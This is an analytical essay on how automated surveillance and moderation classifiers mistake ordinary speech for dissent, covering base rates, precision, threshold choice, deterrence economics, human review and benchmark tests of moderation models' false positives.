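# Automated punishment in surveillance states: how AI systems mistake ordinary behaviour for dissent

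## How an automated system turns a signal into a penalty

Automated punishment means using software to select people for penalties such as fines, blocked accounts, travel bans or detention. In a surveillance state, which routinely monitors its population on a wide scale, the penalty often falls on people the software has marked as dissenters. The software may base this on what they wrote, how they looked or moved on camera, or whom they know. Some of these people are dissenters, but others have told a joke, quoted a slogan or changed their phone number.

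Democracies also use such software. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It finds similar features in democracies and autocracies, including the reuse of administrative records for policing and human checks that operators ignored.

Security agencies publish little about their mistakes. Social media companies publish somewhat more, and their software does a similar job, so much of the detail on how software treats a harmless sentence as an offence comes from content moderation. The comparison is limited because a company can delete a post or close an account but cannot arrest anyone.

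### Three tasks

Most of these systems are built around a classifier, software that assigns an item or a person to a category, usually by computing a score. When the score passes a set threshold, the system flags the item or person. The meaning of the flag depends on which of three tasks the system performs.

One task is matching, in which a camera compares a face or number plate with a watchlist of known people or vehicles. British police do this with live facial recognition vans, where a flag is called an alert, and the company Flock Safety does it with plate readers in more than 6,000 American cities. Whether a match is correct has a definite answer, and an officer can often find it in minutes by checking an identity card. The software can confuse two similar faces, and the watchlist can also be wrong. Sania and colleagues note that several of the national databases behind American plate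 readers are reportedly out of date or erroneous, so a camera may read a plate correctly and still send police after the wrong driver.

Classifying speech or behaviour is harder because the software has no list to check against. It has to assign a meaning to a sentence, a gesture or an expression, and reasonable people may disagree about which meaning is right.

Automated systems also score people by their records and associations. Amsterdam tried this on welfare applicants, and the policing platform in Xinjiang does it with an enormous store of personal data. Israel's Lavender system, which recommends military targets in Gaza, reportedly counted frequent changes of phone and address as signs of militancy, although people in a war zone often change both. Such a score estimates what sort of person someone is, and if the estimate is wrong, often no later event will show it.

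Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that software can confirm who someone is when the state already has a suspect, but is far less reliable at finding "risky" people among millions of strangers. They call this a difference of kind rather than degree. That seems right, and it is a reason not to assume that software is as accurate at detecting disloyalty as it is at matching faces.

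### One post, from collection to appeal

Suppose a government has banned the slogan "Empty the palace" and wants to find its supporters. A schoolteacher posts: "Someone has painted 'Empty the palace' on our wall again. It is a stupid slogan and it will get a child hurt." She opposes the slogan, so a system that worked as intended would leave her alone.

The system first collects the post, but it may miss context that a neighbour would know, such as the teacher's photograph of the wall or the replies in which other parents agree with her. The Oversight Board, which reviews content removals on Facebook and Instagram, considered a similar case in *Nazi quote* (2021). A user had shared a line attributed to Joseph Goebbels, without commentary, to liken Donald Trump's presidency to the Nazi regime. Comments from friends suggested that they understood the point, but Facebook removed the post and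 explained that it looks only at the post itself. The system can also attribute a post to the wrong person, for instance if the teacher's son had borrowed her phone.

The next error can come from the classifier's training, which took place before the teacher wrote anything. Annotators labelled older posts as supporting the slogan or not, and engineers fitted the software to those labels, so a bad instruction to the annotators affects every later step. In the Goebbels case, Facebook had an unpublished rule that any quotation from a listed person counted as support unless the user made some other intent explicit. The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in News Reporting* criticised a similar default that caught journalism. Annotators who follow a rule like that will label quotation as support, and a classifier that accurately reproduces their labels will flag the teacher.

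Even with good instructions, annotators disagree about borderline cases. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), three trained native speakers judged each of 540,000 tweets for hate speech, and they agreed only moderately at the boundary. Censorship makes the training data worse. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law describes an "authoritarian data problem", in which the more tightly a state represses speech, the fewer relevant examples it has for training. People who would have quoted the slogan to condemn it presumably keep quiet too, so the classifier has few sentences like the teacher's to learn from.

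The trained classifier gives her post a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The banned words raise the score whatever her reason for writing them. Philosophers of language distinguish using a phrase to express its meaning from mentioning it to talk about the phrase or someone else's words. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested language models on replies that quote hateful or false claims in order to rebut them. GPT-4, which made the fewest errors overall, still mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. GPT-4 is an old model, but the confusion persists. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples of models blocking requests that mention harmful procedures, even though the criterion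 in their instructions did not call for blocking them.

Somebody also has to choose the threshold. The system flags the teacher at 0.80 but not at 0.90, where it also misses some people who do support the slogan. Tonneau and colleagues looked for a threshold that would catch most hate speech on Twitter without flagging much else, and found none in eight languages. A language model that answers only yes or no has no visible threshold, but the trade-off remains. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets only by flagging a great many harmless ones. The choice is also political. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe Chinese authorities tightening controls around sensitive moments and loosening them after a backlash, so a post that passes one month might not pass the next.

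When an automated system flags a post for review, it passes on very little context. In the Oversight Board's 2025 case *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, an Instagram user posted a poem across eight images, criticising President Javier Milei's government and urging readers to protest. Meta's software flagged the second image, which contained two slurs, but missed the fourth, which repeated one of them. It sent the second image to a moderator, who could not see the other seven and judged it hateful. The Board thought it "virtually impossible" for a reviewer to reach the right answer from that one image.

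Meta then deleted the image and put a strike on the user's account. A government could do much more to the teacher, and the penalty can be out of proportion to a flag based on three words. Officials can also use such a system for another purpose. During the pandemic, Chinese health codes gave each person a colour, and red could mean confinement at home. In Henan province in 2022, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest, so the restriction did not come from a classifier's mistake.

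The last stage is appeal, which requires the teacher to know what to appeal against. Facebook apparently never told the user in the Goebbels case which rule the post had broken. In the Argentine case, a second reviewer upheld the removal, and Meta restored the image only after the Board had taken up the case. Gizmodo reported of another set of cases that Meta does not require its moderators to write down their reasons, so an appeal body may be unable to find out what went wrong. The reversal rate, the share of contested decisions that reviewers overturn, does not measure how often the system errs, because it leaves out everyone who never complained.

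### Counting the errors

In an example with invented numbers, the system screens 1,000 people who have posted the words "Empty the palace", and 20 of them support the slogan.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the slogan | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Does not support it | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The false positives are the 49 people, including the teacher, whom the system flags although they do not belong to the target category. The false negatives are the 4 members of the category whom it fails to flag. The base rate is the share of the screened population that belongs to the category, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

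Two further measures are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of people outside the target category whom the system flags, 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 16 out of 65, or about 25%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 5%, or say that the system classified 947 of the 1,000 people correctly, even though about three out of four people it flagged were outside the target category. Precision is the figure that matters to a person who has been flagged, or to an official deciding whether to believe the flag. It depends on the base rate as well as the software, and it falls as the target becomes rarer.

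### A correct flag can also be a wrong

Suppose engineers eliminate all the classifier's errors, both the 49 false positives, including the teacher, and the 4 false negatives. The system then flags exactly the 20 people who support the slogan. If people have a right to support it, the system now wrongly penalises 20 people for their opinions, up from 16 before the errors were fixed.

A state may punish someone it has mistaken for a dissenter, or it may punish someone for dissent that it identified correctly but that was lawful or protected. Discussions of error rates often conflate these two wrongs. Better accuracy reduces only the first, and the system may well find more people whose dissent was protected.

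*Glukhin v. Russia* (European Court of Human Rights, 2023) shows that a person can be identified correctly and still be punished unjustifiably. Russian police monitoring the internet found pictures on a public Telegram channel of Nikolay Glukhin demonstrating alone in the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. By his account, they used facial recognition to identify him from screenshots, collected camera footage from stations he had passed through, and several days later used live facial recognition to find and arrest him. A Russian court convicted him of failing to give prior notice of his demonstration. The European Court held that both the conviction and the use of his biometric data were unjustified. It added that using facial recognition against peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or action because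 they fear being flagged.

Whether a flag counts as a mistake also depends on the category the operator has declared. Meta once removed a Facebook post containing the Iranian protest slogan "death to Khamenei", and the Oversight Board overturned the removal because Meta had taken a political expression literally. The flag was a false positive for incitement to violence, but it would have been correct if the category had been hostility to the Supreme Leader. A government can therefore lower its published error rate by defining the offence more broadly, without changing the software.

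### From a lead to a penalty with no human involved

The consequences of a flag depend heavily on what has to happen before anyone acts on it. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) treats automation as a spectrum, with full automation at the end where no person has any part in the output or in the action that follows. The usual labels for the rest of the spectrum are unreliable. In that guide a human "over the loop" approves or overrides each output before anything happens, while in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) the same phrase describes someone who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It is safer to ask what would happen to the teacher:

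1. The flag is only a lead. An investigator reads her whole post and needs other grounds before anyone can act.
2. The system proposes a penalty, which takes effect only if an official approves it.
3. The system schedules a penalty, which takes effect in an hour unless an official cancels it.
4. The penalty takes effect at once, and a person looks at the case only if she appeals or an auditor happens to pick it.
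5. The penalty takes effect and no person ever looks.

The largest step on this scale is from requiring an official's approval for a penalty to only letting the official cancel it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call an approval requirement a gate and a veto window a switch, and they point out that an influential older scale of automation treats the step between them as just another increment. If the official is at lunch, nothing happens to the teacher under an approval requirement, but her account is shut off under a veto window. The shutoff is an automated penalty, meaning one that a flag triggers before any person has examined the case.

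Human approval protects a flagged person only if the official examines the case, which requires evidence, time and the power to reject the flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that case-by-case approval becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high. The Israeli military stated that analysts verified Lavender's targets, but investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues describe 20-second checks, just long enough to confirm that the target was male. The moderator in the Argentine case had only one of the eight images, and Meta's guidance generally gave reviewers no discretion to work out what a user had meant.

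One country, or one platform, can operate at several of these degrees at once. Law describes a WeChat user whose joke about Xi Jinping and immortality never reached a colleague, apparently because software had blocked it. He writes that ambiguous material on Chinese platforms still goes to human censors. It is legally unclear where in such a chain the decision is made. European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and in the *SCHUFA* case the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. By that reasoning, an agency could not avoid the rule merely by calling its output a score.

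The same classifier can be tolerable at one degree of automation and harmful at another. Tonneau and colleagues found that the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half of all hateful tweets, which makes the scores useful for deciding what a human moderator should read first. The scores were a poor basis for automatic removal, and the models were prone to misclassify tweets that quoted hate rather than expressed it. A moderator working down from the highest scores would probably reach the teacher's post quite early and see from her second sentence that it had been misclassified.

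## What theory predicts about false positives

In the schoolteacher's example, one in 50 people who posted the slogan supported it. A state that screens its whole population for dissidents is looking for a much rarer group, and when the target is rare enough, most flags are wrong even if the software is very accurate.

### Ten million people, a thousand targets

Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million organise for a banned movement, and the software used to find them has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 990 of the organisers, along with 99,990 of the other 9,999,000 people. Of the 100,980 flags, 990 are correct, so the precision is just under 1%.

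With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

For half the flags to be correct, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, which gives f = bd / (1 − b). Here that is 0.0001 × 0.99 / 0.9999, or about 1 in 10,000. The false positive rate must therefore be roughly as low as the base rate, a hundred times lower than the 1% in the example. Detecting every organiser would barely help, since it would add only 10 correct flags to about 100,000 wrong ones.

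The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examines the same problem in American security agencies, which use lie detector tests to look for spies among their staff. Its example has 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than any polygraph is likely to be in practice. If the agency set the threshold to catch 8 of the spies, about 1,600 loyal employees would also fail. The report also applies the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. With this higher base rate, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty. Police who have seen a tool work well on suspects have therefore learned little about how it would perform on a crowd.

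### Screening every day

Those figures describe a single screening, but cameras and message filters run every day. If we first assume that each day's errors are independent, someone outside the target category has a 1 − (1 − f)^365 chance of being flagged at least once in a year. The table applies this formula to the country of 10 million, with the detection rate still at 99%.

| False positive rate | Wrong flags in one screening | Precision of one screening | People wrongly flagged at least once in a year |
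|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99,990 | 1% | 9.7 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,999 | 9% | 3.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 358,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 91% | 36,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 99% | 3,600 |

Real errors are probably not independent. If a man's movements look suspicious on Monday because he works nights, they will look suspicious on Tuesday too. In the extreme case, the system wrongly flags the same people every day. At a false positive rate of 1%, there are still about 36 million wrong flags a year, but they all fall on the same 99,990 people.

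How much a second check helps also depends on how correlated the errors are. If they are independent, acting only on people whom the system flags on two separate days would cut the false positive rate from 1% to 1 in 10,000 and raise precision from 1% to about 50%, while lowering the detection rate only to 98%. The second flag adds nothing if the errors are perfectly correlated. A second program trained on the same labels may not add much either, because it is likely to make many of the same mistakes.

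Errors can also be correlated across people. If a joke about the ruler spreads to 100,000 phones in an evening and the classifier wrongly flags it as dissent, the state gets 100,000 false positives at once, quite possibly when its officials are already nervous.

### The threshold a ruler would choose

The best setting for the threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that a person belongs to the target category. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the person then costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and not flagging costs p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice whenever

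p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is a simple case of a rule that Elkan (2001) derived for any set of costs in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If his maxim is read as a ratio of costs, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

*Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) quotes Stalin's secret police chief, Nikolai Ezhov, telling his officials that ten innocent people should suffer rather than one spy get away. That implies punishing anyone with at least a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being a spy. Stalin himself set a lower threshold, saying that citizens should report suspected enemies even if they were right only 5% of the time. A 5% threshold makes sense for someone who thinks missing an enemy is 19 times as bad as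 punishing an innocent person.

In the country of 10 million, a ruler would act on all 100,980 flags if he considered missing an organiser more than about 101 times as bad as punishing an innocent person. If he put the ratio above 10,000, he would punish people at random, without evidence. If C_FP is zero, the threshold is zero and he flags everyone. Elkan points out that flagging everyone is also the best policy when a false positive is better for the decision-maker than correctly leaving someone alone. An official with an arrest quota may be in that position, because an innocent prisoner counts towards the quota as much as a guilty one.

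Even a ruler without scruples usually has some reason to avoid punishing the innocent, such as the expense of prisons. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) show that the cost of punishment alone can justify a bias against wrongful convictions. Automated penalties weaken that restraint because blocking an account costs the state almost nothing.

In the model of Gregory and colleagues, a ruler with worse information removes more people, because he would rather knowingly remove innocent people than be overthrown. He falls if the share of enemies in the population exceeds some limit, and his police label people as enemies or not, with a certain chance of being right. If a is the share of enemies, t the share he can survive and q the fraction of people labelled enemies who really are, he has to remove a fraction (a − t) / (q − t) of the population. Suppose that 10% are enemies and he can survive 5%. With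 perfect labels he removes 5.3% of the population. If the police are right about each person 90% of the time, only half the people they label as enemies are enemies, and he removes 11% of the population, more people than there are enemies. If the police are right 80% of the time, he removes 19%, and more than two thirds of those removed are innocent.

All these rules require a true probability, but a classifier's score often isn't one. Engineers commonly train on equal numbers from both categories, because otherwise the rare one would hardly appear. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a probability from one base rate to another. If the teacher's score of 0.83 was a true probability in a balanced sample, it corresponds to about 9% among the people who posted the slogan, 2% of whom support it, and to about 1 in 2,000 in the country of 10 million. In the country-wide case, an official who reads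 0.83 as "83% likely to be a dissident" would overestimate the probability by a factor of about 1,700.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice between the two errors "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Wrongful flags waste police time and breed resentment, while missed opponents can organise unseen. They argue that the dilemma is especially hard for autocrats because real threats are rare, citizens adapt to surveillance and officials distort the data. They also claim that better AI can never remove the trade-off, only change where it appears.

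The rarity argument does not support such a strong claim. They write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, which is true if the error rates stay the same. But the National Research Council points out that a more accurate test reduces both kinds of error, whereas moving the threshold trades one for the other. The trade-off still exists at a false positive rate of 1 in a million, but the state in the table then wrongly flags 10 people and misses 10 organisers, which would worry few rulers.

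Some tasks allow a system to get closer to that row than others. Matching a clear photograph against a short watchlist can come fairly close, as the low false alert counts reported by London's police suggest. Detecting disloyalty is harder because a supporter and an opponent of a banned slogan may leave identical data, in which case more computing power cannot tell them apart. The state could distinguish some of these people by collecting more data about each, so the limit depends partly on how far its surveillance reaches.

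The argument from adaptation applies Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. When people learn that the police watch for certain words or routes, they switch to coded language or leave their phones at home, and a model trained on last month's behaviour becomes less accurate. Nathan Law pointed out that repression also leaves less training data. These problems make the software worse, but they do not show that it must fail. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves say that the state often has the advantage at first, and a better language model might pick up new slang within days. Evasion also makes recruiting harder, because an organiser who avoids detection by speaking only to trusted friends in person is difficult for others to join.

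Their point about officials is the most convincing of the three, and the Soviet archives support it. In July 1937 Ezhov's order for mass repression set limits of about 269,000 executions and prison sentences. It invited regional police chiefs to ask for more, and they did. According to Gregory and colleagues, the total reached about 767,000. They note that Soviet factory managers, by contrast, lobbied for lower targets. In the Perm region the police arrested 4,142 people in an operation against Germans, of whom 390 were German, a precision of about 9%. Software trained on those files would have learned to label many other people as German. A central government could partly bypass its local officials by collecting data directly, but someone would still have to tell the software which people in past cases were real enemies.

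Human review is supposed to catch such mistakes, but Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that it creates a bottleneck. One reviewer spending an hour on each of the 100,980 flags would need more than 50 years. At 20 seconds each, the time reportedly spent on each of Lavender's targets, the work would take 14 weeks, but the review would be close to worthless. Better AI might make a real difference here, because a language model could read every file cheaply. But it would raise precision only to the extent that its errors were independent of the first system's.

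So the dilemma is not inevitable. A state with honestly recorded data and a narrow matching task could largely escape it by improving the software. But if police gain from false arrests, the state could spend a great deal on better software and see little change.

### Mistakes and the incentive to comply

Economists have a separate argument that false positives defeat their own purpose. Someone considering an offence compares the chance of punishment if she commits it with the chance of punishment if she does not. For a person who cares only about the average outcome, the condition for obeying the law is:

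penalty × (chance of punishment if guilty − chance if innocent) > gain from the offence

In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) derive from earlier work by the economist Ivan Png that punishing more innocent people narrows the gap between the payoffs of obeying and breaking the law just as much as letting more guilty people go, because it lowers the reward for obedience.

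A system with low precision can still deter people, because precision does not appear in the condition for deterrence. In the country of 10 million, 99 out of 100 flags are wrong, but an organiser has a 99% chance of being flagged and everyone else has a 1% chance, a gap of 98 percentage points. If each flag led to a penalty, a single screening would deter people almost as well as a perfect system.

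Repeated screening can remove most of the incentive to obey. With daily screening, independent errors and a penalty for anyone flagged during the year, an innocent person has a 97% chance of punishment and an organiser nearly 100%, so obeying lowers the risk by less than three percentage points. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the same 1% of innocent people are flagged every day. They have no incentive to obey because they are punished whatever they do, while most people keep their full incentive.

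Rizzolli and Stanca tested the theory on 192 students in Milan. Each student decided whether to steal €10 from an anonymous partner, knowing the exact chance of a €10 fine for thieves and for honest players. In the first study, with 48 students, 29.2% stole when the fines contained no errors. When half the thieves escaped the fine, 81.3% stole. When all the thieves were fined but so were half the honest players, 86.5% stole. In the second study, with 144 new students, 75.0% stole when thieves could escape and 91.7% stole when honest players could be fined, a larger difference than in the first study.

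The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted the players' starting money, so the students seem to have responded to financial incentives rather than to a special aversion to injustice. A fine hurts more when a player has less money, and an honest player has less than one who has just stolen €10.

The experiment is little guide to how many errors a harsh state can make and still deter people. The fine equalled the amount stolen, so a thief only broke even under perfect enforcement, and any error made stealing profitable on average. If the penalty were 100 times the gain, the guilty would need only a slightly higher chance of punishment than the innocent, just over one percentage point, for the penalty to deter. A severe penalty can therefore deter even when the software is inaccurate, but the innocent people it flags suffer the same penalty.

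Researchers also disagree about which errors weaken deterrence. Rizzolli and Stanca report the economist Henrik Lando's objection that mistakes of identity do not weaken it. A man who might be arrested for a slogan someone else painted runs that risk whether or not he paints slogans himself, so the risk gives him no reason to start. Lando's argument applies to face-matching errors, where an offence happened but the software picked the wrong person. It does not apply to the teacher, because there was no offence and her own writing triggered the flag.

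The teacher can also post nothing, an option the theft game left out. In the earlier example, the system flagged 5% of the people who used the banned words without supporting them. If the fine is 1,000, warning other parents costs her 50 on average, and silence costs nothing. This is a chilling effect in economic terms. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued more generally that mistaken punishment discourages useful activities as well as harmful ones, though a ruler who wants a quiet population may not see that as a drawback.

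### Fear without accuracy

The calculations about incentives assume that people know the error rates, but in a surveillance state hardly anyone does. Inaccurate punishment may therefore still deter people. The economist Isaac Ehrlich made this argument about courts in 1982. People who cannot tell that a convict was innocent will take the conviction as a sign that offenders rarely escape punishment, so a wrongful conviction can deter them as effectively as a correct one.

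The National Research Council considered a similar case with lie detectors. Several American agencies seemed to set their thresholds so that very few employees failed. Such a test catches few spies, but the Council thought it might still deter some, especially if staff were unsure where the threshold was. Deterrence would weaken if everyone knew that nobody failed.

*AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, an essay on Schneier on Security, also lists uncertainty as a cause of chilling effects, along with surveillance itself, personalisation and authority. The essay draws on a book about chilling effects by the legal scholar Jon Penney and argues that the effects of these causes add up. People censor themselves and conform, and the loss extends well beyond politics. Same-sex relationships, for example, became legal only after people had lived for decades in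 ways that the law and most of their neighbours condemned. If surveillance had deterred them, the change might never have come. The essay gives no measurements, so it supports the claim that fear can silence people but doesn't show how much a given system silences them.

There is better evidence that surveillance reduces protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of unrest. Unrest led governments to buy more of it, which reduced later unrest. This counts against any theory in which such systems simply backfire, but it does not show that inaccurate systems work. Lucas Laursen's *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* attributes the effect to the police identifying protesters more easily, a matching task that the software does fairly well.

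Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that fear works for a time and call it the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They expect the bluff to fail for two reasons. The first is what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Frightened people feign loyalty, so the ruler sees no trouble in his own data until it has begun. The second is backlash once people see the system make mistakes or serve corrupt officials. Their main example is China's protests of November 2022, which followed almost three years of lockdowns enforced partly by health codes.

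The point about feigned loyalty is persuasive, and it gets stronger as fear spreads, because a ruler can learn almost nothing from a population that never complains. The case for backlash is weaker. The protesters of 2022 were angry about the lockdowns as a whole, so it is hard to say how much false positives contributed. The authorities also detained some of the protesters afterwards. Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people trust an algorithm less after watching it make mistakes. But the people in that research were free to ignore the algorithm, while someone whose travel permit has turned red may still have to stay at home, even if they trust the system less.

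Backlash also matters more when the state needs people to carry out its penalties. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, an October 2026 follow-up that the Journal of Democracy summarises on its page about Lian, argues that autocrats still rely on enforcers who can shirk, defect or disobey. A police officer who thinks the software is usually wrong may not visit the people it flags, but an automated fine doesn't depend on an officer's cooperation.

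## Controlled tests of software that reads speech, gestures and expressions

How far a flag can be trusted depends partly on how often the software flags harmless items and how often it misses the ones it is meant to catch. Security agencies rarely publish these error rates, but researchers can measure them on similar software by running it on items that people have already labelled and counting both kinds of mistake. Most of these tests concern hate speech or dangerous requests rather than dissent. They still help explain why software would flag someone like the schoolteacher, because political speech is also full of quotation, anger and taboo words.

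### Thirteen models on the same items

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) uses about 1,400 English items from seven existing test collections, roughly half harmful and half benign. They include questions put to chatbots, statements about minorities and descriptions of immoral acts. The general-purpose models chose whether to flag each item (option A) or leave it alone (option B). The guards in the table are models built specifically for moderation. Hu left the descriptions of immoral acts out of the guards' test, so their figures are only roughly comparable with those of the general-purpose models.

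| Model | Type | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 4% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 5% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | General | 6% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | General | 10% | 19% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General | 10% | 54% |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 15% | 26% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | General | 17% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 19% | 9% |
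| Aegis 7B | Guard | 19% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General | 27% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | General | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 85% | 8% |

These are small models and most date from 2024, so the best current models probably make fewer mistakes. Still, the results differed widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Llama and Mistral both flagged a benign machine-generated sentence in which the speaker calls coming out to their parents hard but freeing. OLMo let through a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

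Accuracy alone does not show these differences. Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-5.4 mini both classified about 86% of the items correctly, but Qwen flagged nearly twice as many benign items and missed fewer than half as many harmful ones. An agency that compared them only on accuracy would have no reason to prefer either, although Qwen would flag far more innocent people.

Much of the 85% figure reflects a tendency to pick option A, whatever it stands for. When Hu repeated part of the test with the letters swapped, so that A meant leaving the item alone, Llama's average false positive rate across the three collections retested fell from 88% to 37%. OLMo had the opposite tendency, and its false positive rate on the descriptions of immoral acts rose from 3% to 73% after the swap. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama trained to reason before it answers, flagged only 17% of benign items under the original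 lettering. The error rate therefore depends on both the model and the wording of its instructions, and a police force could change its list of suspects considerably by rephrasing a question.

Hu also compared each model's confidence with its accuracy. All six main general-purpose models were overconfident, and on benign items Llama's confidence exceeded its accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points. A simple statistical correction made the confidence figures more realistic but changed none of the decisions.

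This matters for human review because a short-staffed agency might send reviewers only the cases the software is least confident about. When Hu simulated this by removing the least confident half of the decisions, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate on the remainder fell from 14% to 4%. OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%, so more than a third of its mistakes would never have reached a reviewer.

### Slurs and swear words

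AutoMod, a tool for streamers on the live-streaming site Twitch, flags suspect chat messages for a moderator. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets through AutoMod on private streams, with its hate filters at their strictest. It flagged 22% of the hateful comments and 16% of the benign ones. On one dataset, designed to fool hate classifiers, it flagged 41% of both kinds, so a flag there gave no information about whether the comment was hateful.

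AutoMod seems to make these errors because it reacts mainly to particular words. About 90% of the hateful comments it missed contained no profanity, while nearly three quarters of the benign comments it flagged in the dataset designed to fool classifiers did. When the researchers took 110 of the hateful comments it had missed and replaced the names of the groups they attacked with slurs, AutoMod caught all of them.

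To test for the opposite error, the researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write inoffensive sentences around them, for example to educate readers or to empower the group concerned. Twitch's rules allow some otherwise forbidden words when they are used to empower and the intent is clear. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Because every sentence contained a sensitive phrase, these figures don't describe ordinary chat. They are closer to the teacher's situation, because her post also contains the banned slogan.

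AutoMod was also easy to evade. Small changes such as added spaces or altered spelling cut its detection rate from 100% to as little as 4%, although it still recognised most disguised versions of the most notorious slurs. Evasion probably makes a word filter less precise in practice than in a test, because a committed activist will learn to disguise a banned slogan, while a teacher who quotes it to condemn it has no reason to.

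Shukla and colleagues also describe a study by David Hartmann and colleagues (2025) of moderation software that technology companies sell to other businesses. Most of the products missed veiled hatred but flagged too much counter-speech, which argues against hatred, and too many reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. Many relied on words for groups, such as "black", to flag text.

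Dialect can cause similar mistakes. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators were more likely to call tweets in African American English offensive, and that classifiers trained on their labels reproduced the bias. Annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers drew their attention to the dialect. Safety-Flag does not break down its results by dialect, so it cannot show whether newer models have overcome this bias.

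### Rules about intent

Modern language models can follow written instructions, so an operator could in principle tell them to ignore quotations and jokes. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* tests whether this works. The four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received one rule at a time. One rule covered offensive language but exempted mild, joking or quoted uses. Another covered only the writer's harmful intent, and a third only practical instructions for doing harm.

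Under the rule about offensive language, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the offending comments in a large collection from news sites, but only 63% of its decisions were correct. Of the 37 errors in every 100 decisions, at most 6 were missed comments and at least 31 were acceptable comments that it flagged. Under the rule about intent, 91% of its decisions were correct even though it missed two thirds of the comments with harmful intent, because such comments were rare.

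The models also had trouble telling the rules apart. Llama-3.1-70B flagged a user's question about how to kill someone and get away with it under both the rule on harmful intent and the rule on instructions, although the question contained no instructions. In a collection of real conversations with chatbots, GPT-5.2 got both answers right in only 17% of the cases where these two rules called for different answers. If a law forbade organising a strike but allowed people to say they would like one, software with this weakness might well flag both, even if its instructions stated the law correctly.

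### Topic, irony and counter-speech

Offensive words explain only some of the false positives. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4o nearly 78,000 comments that human annotators had judged benign. The model was more likely to misjudge comments with offensive words, but comments without them were more than five times as common and made up about half of the false positives. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, called the comment "Yes you are." toxic when it stood alone.

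To see what else might matter, the researchers asked three models to imagine who had written each comment and in what situation. Politics, debate and conspiracy theories featured more strongly in the scenes invented for wrongly flagged comments than in those for correctly judged ones. This is weak evidence about how the models reach their decisions, because an invented scene may be unrelated to the original judgment.

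A second experiment tested the effect of topic directly. The researchers gave each of 5,000 benign comments an opening phrase that placed it in a discussion about politics. Compared with a neutral opening, this raised the false positive rate by 0.26 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.90 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mentioning Republicans raised it more than mentioning Democrats in all three models. These effects are small, and the choice of model matters much more. But a system that used GPT-4 Turbo to screen a million harmless comments would wrongly flag about 2,600 more of them if the discussion were political.

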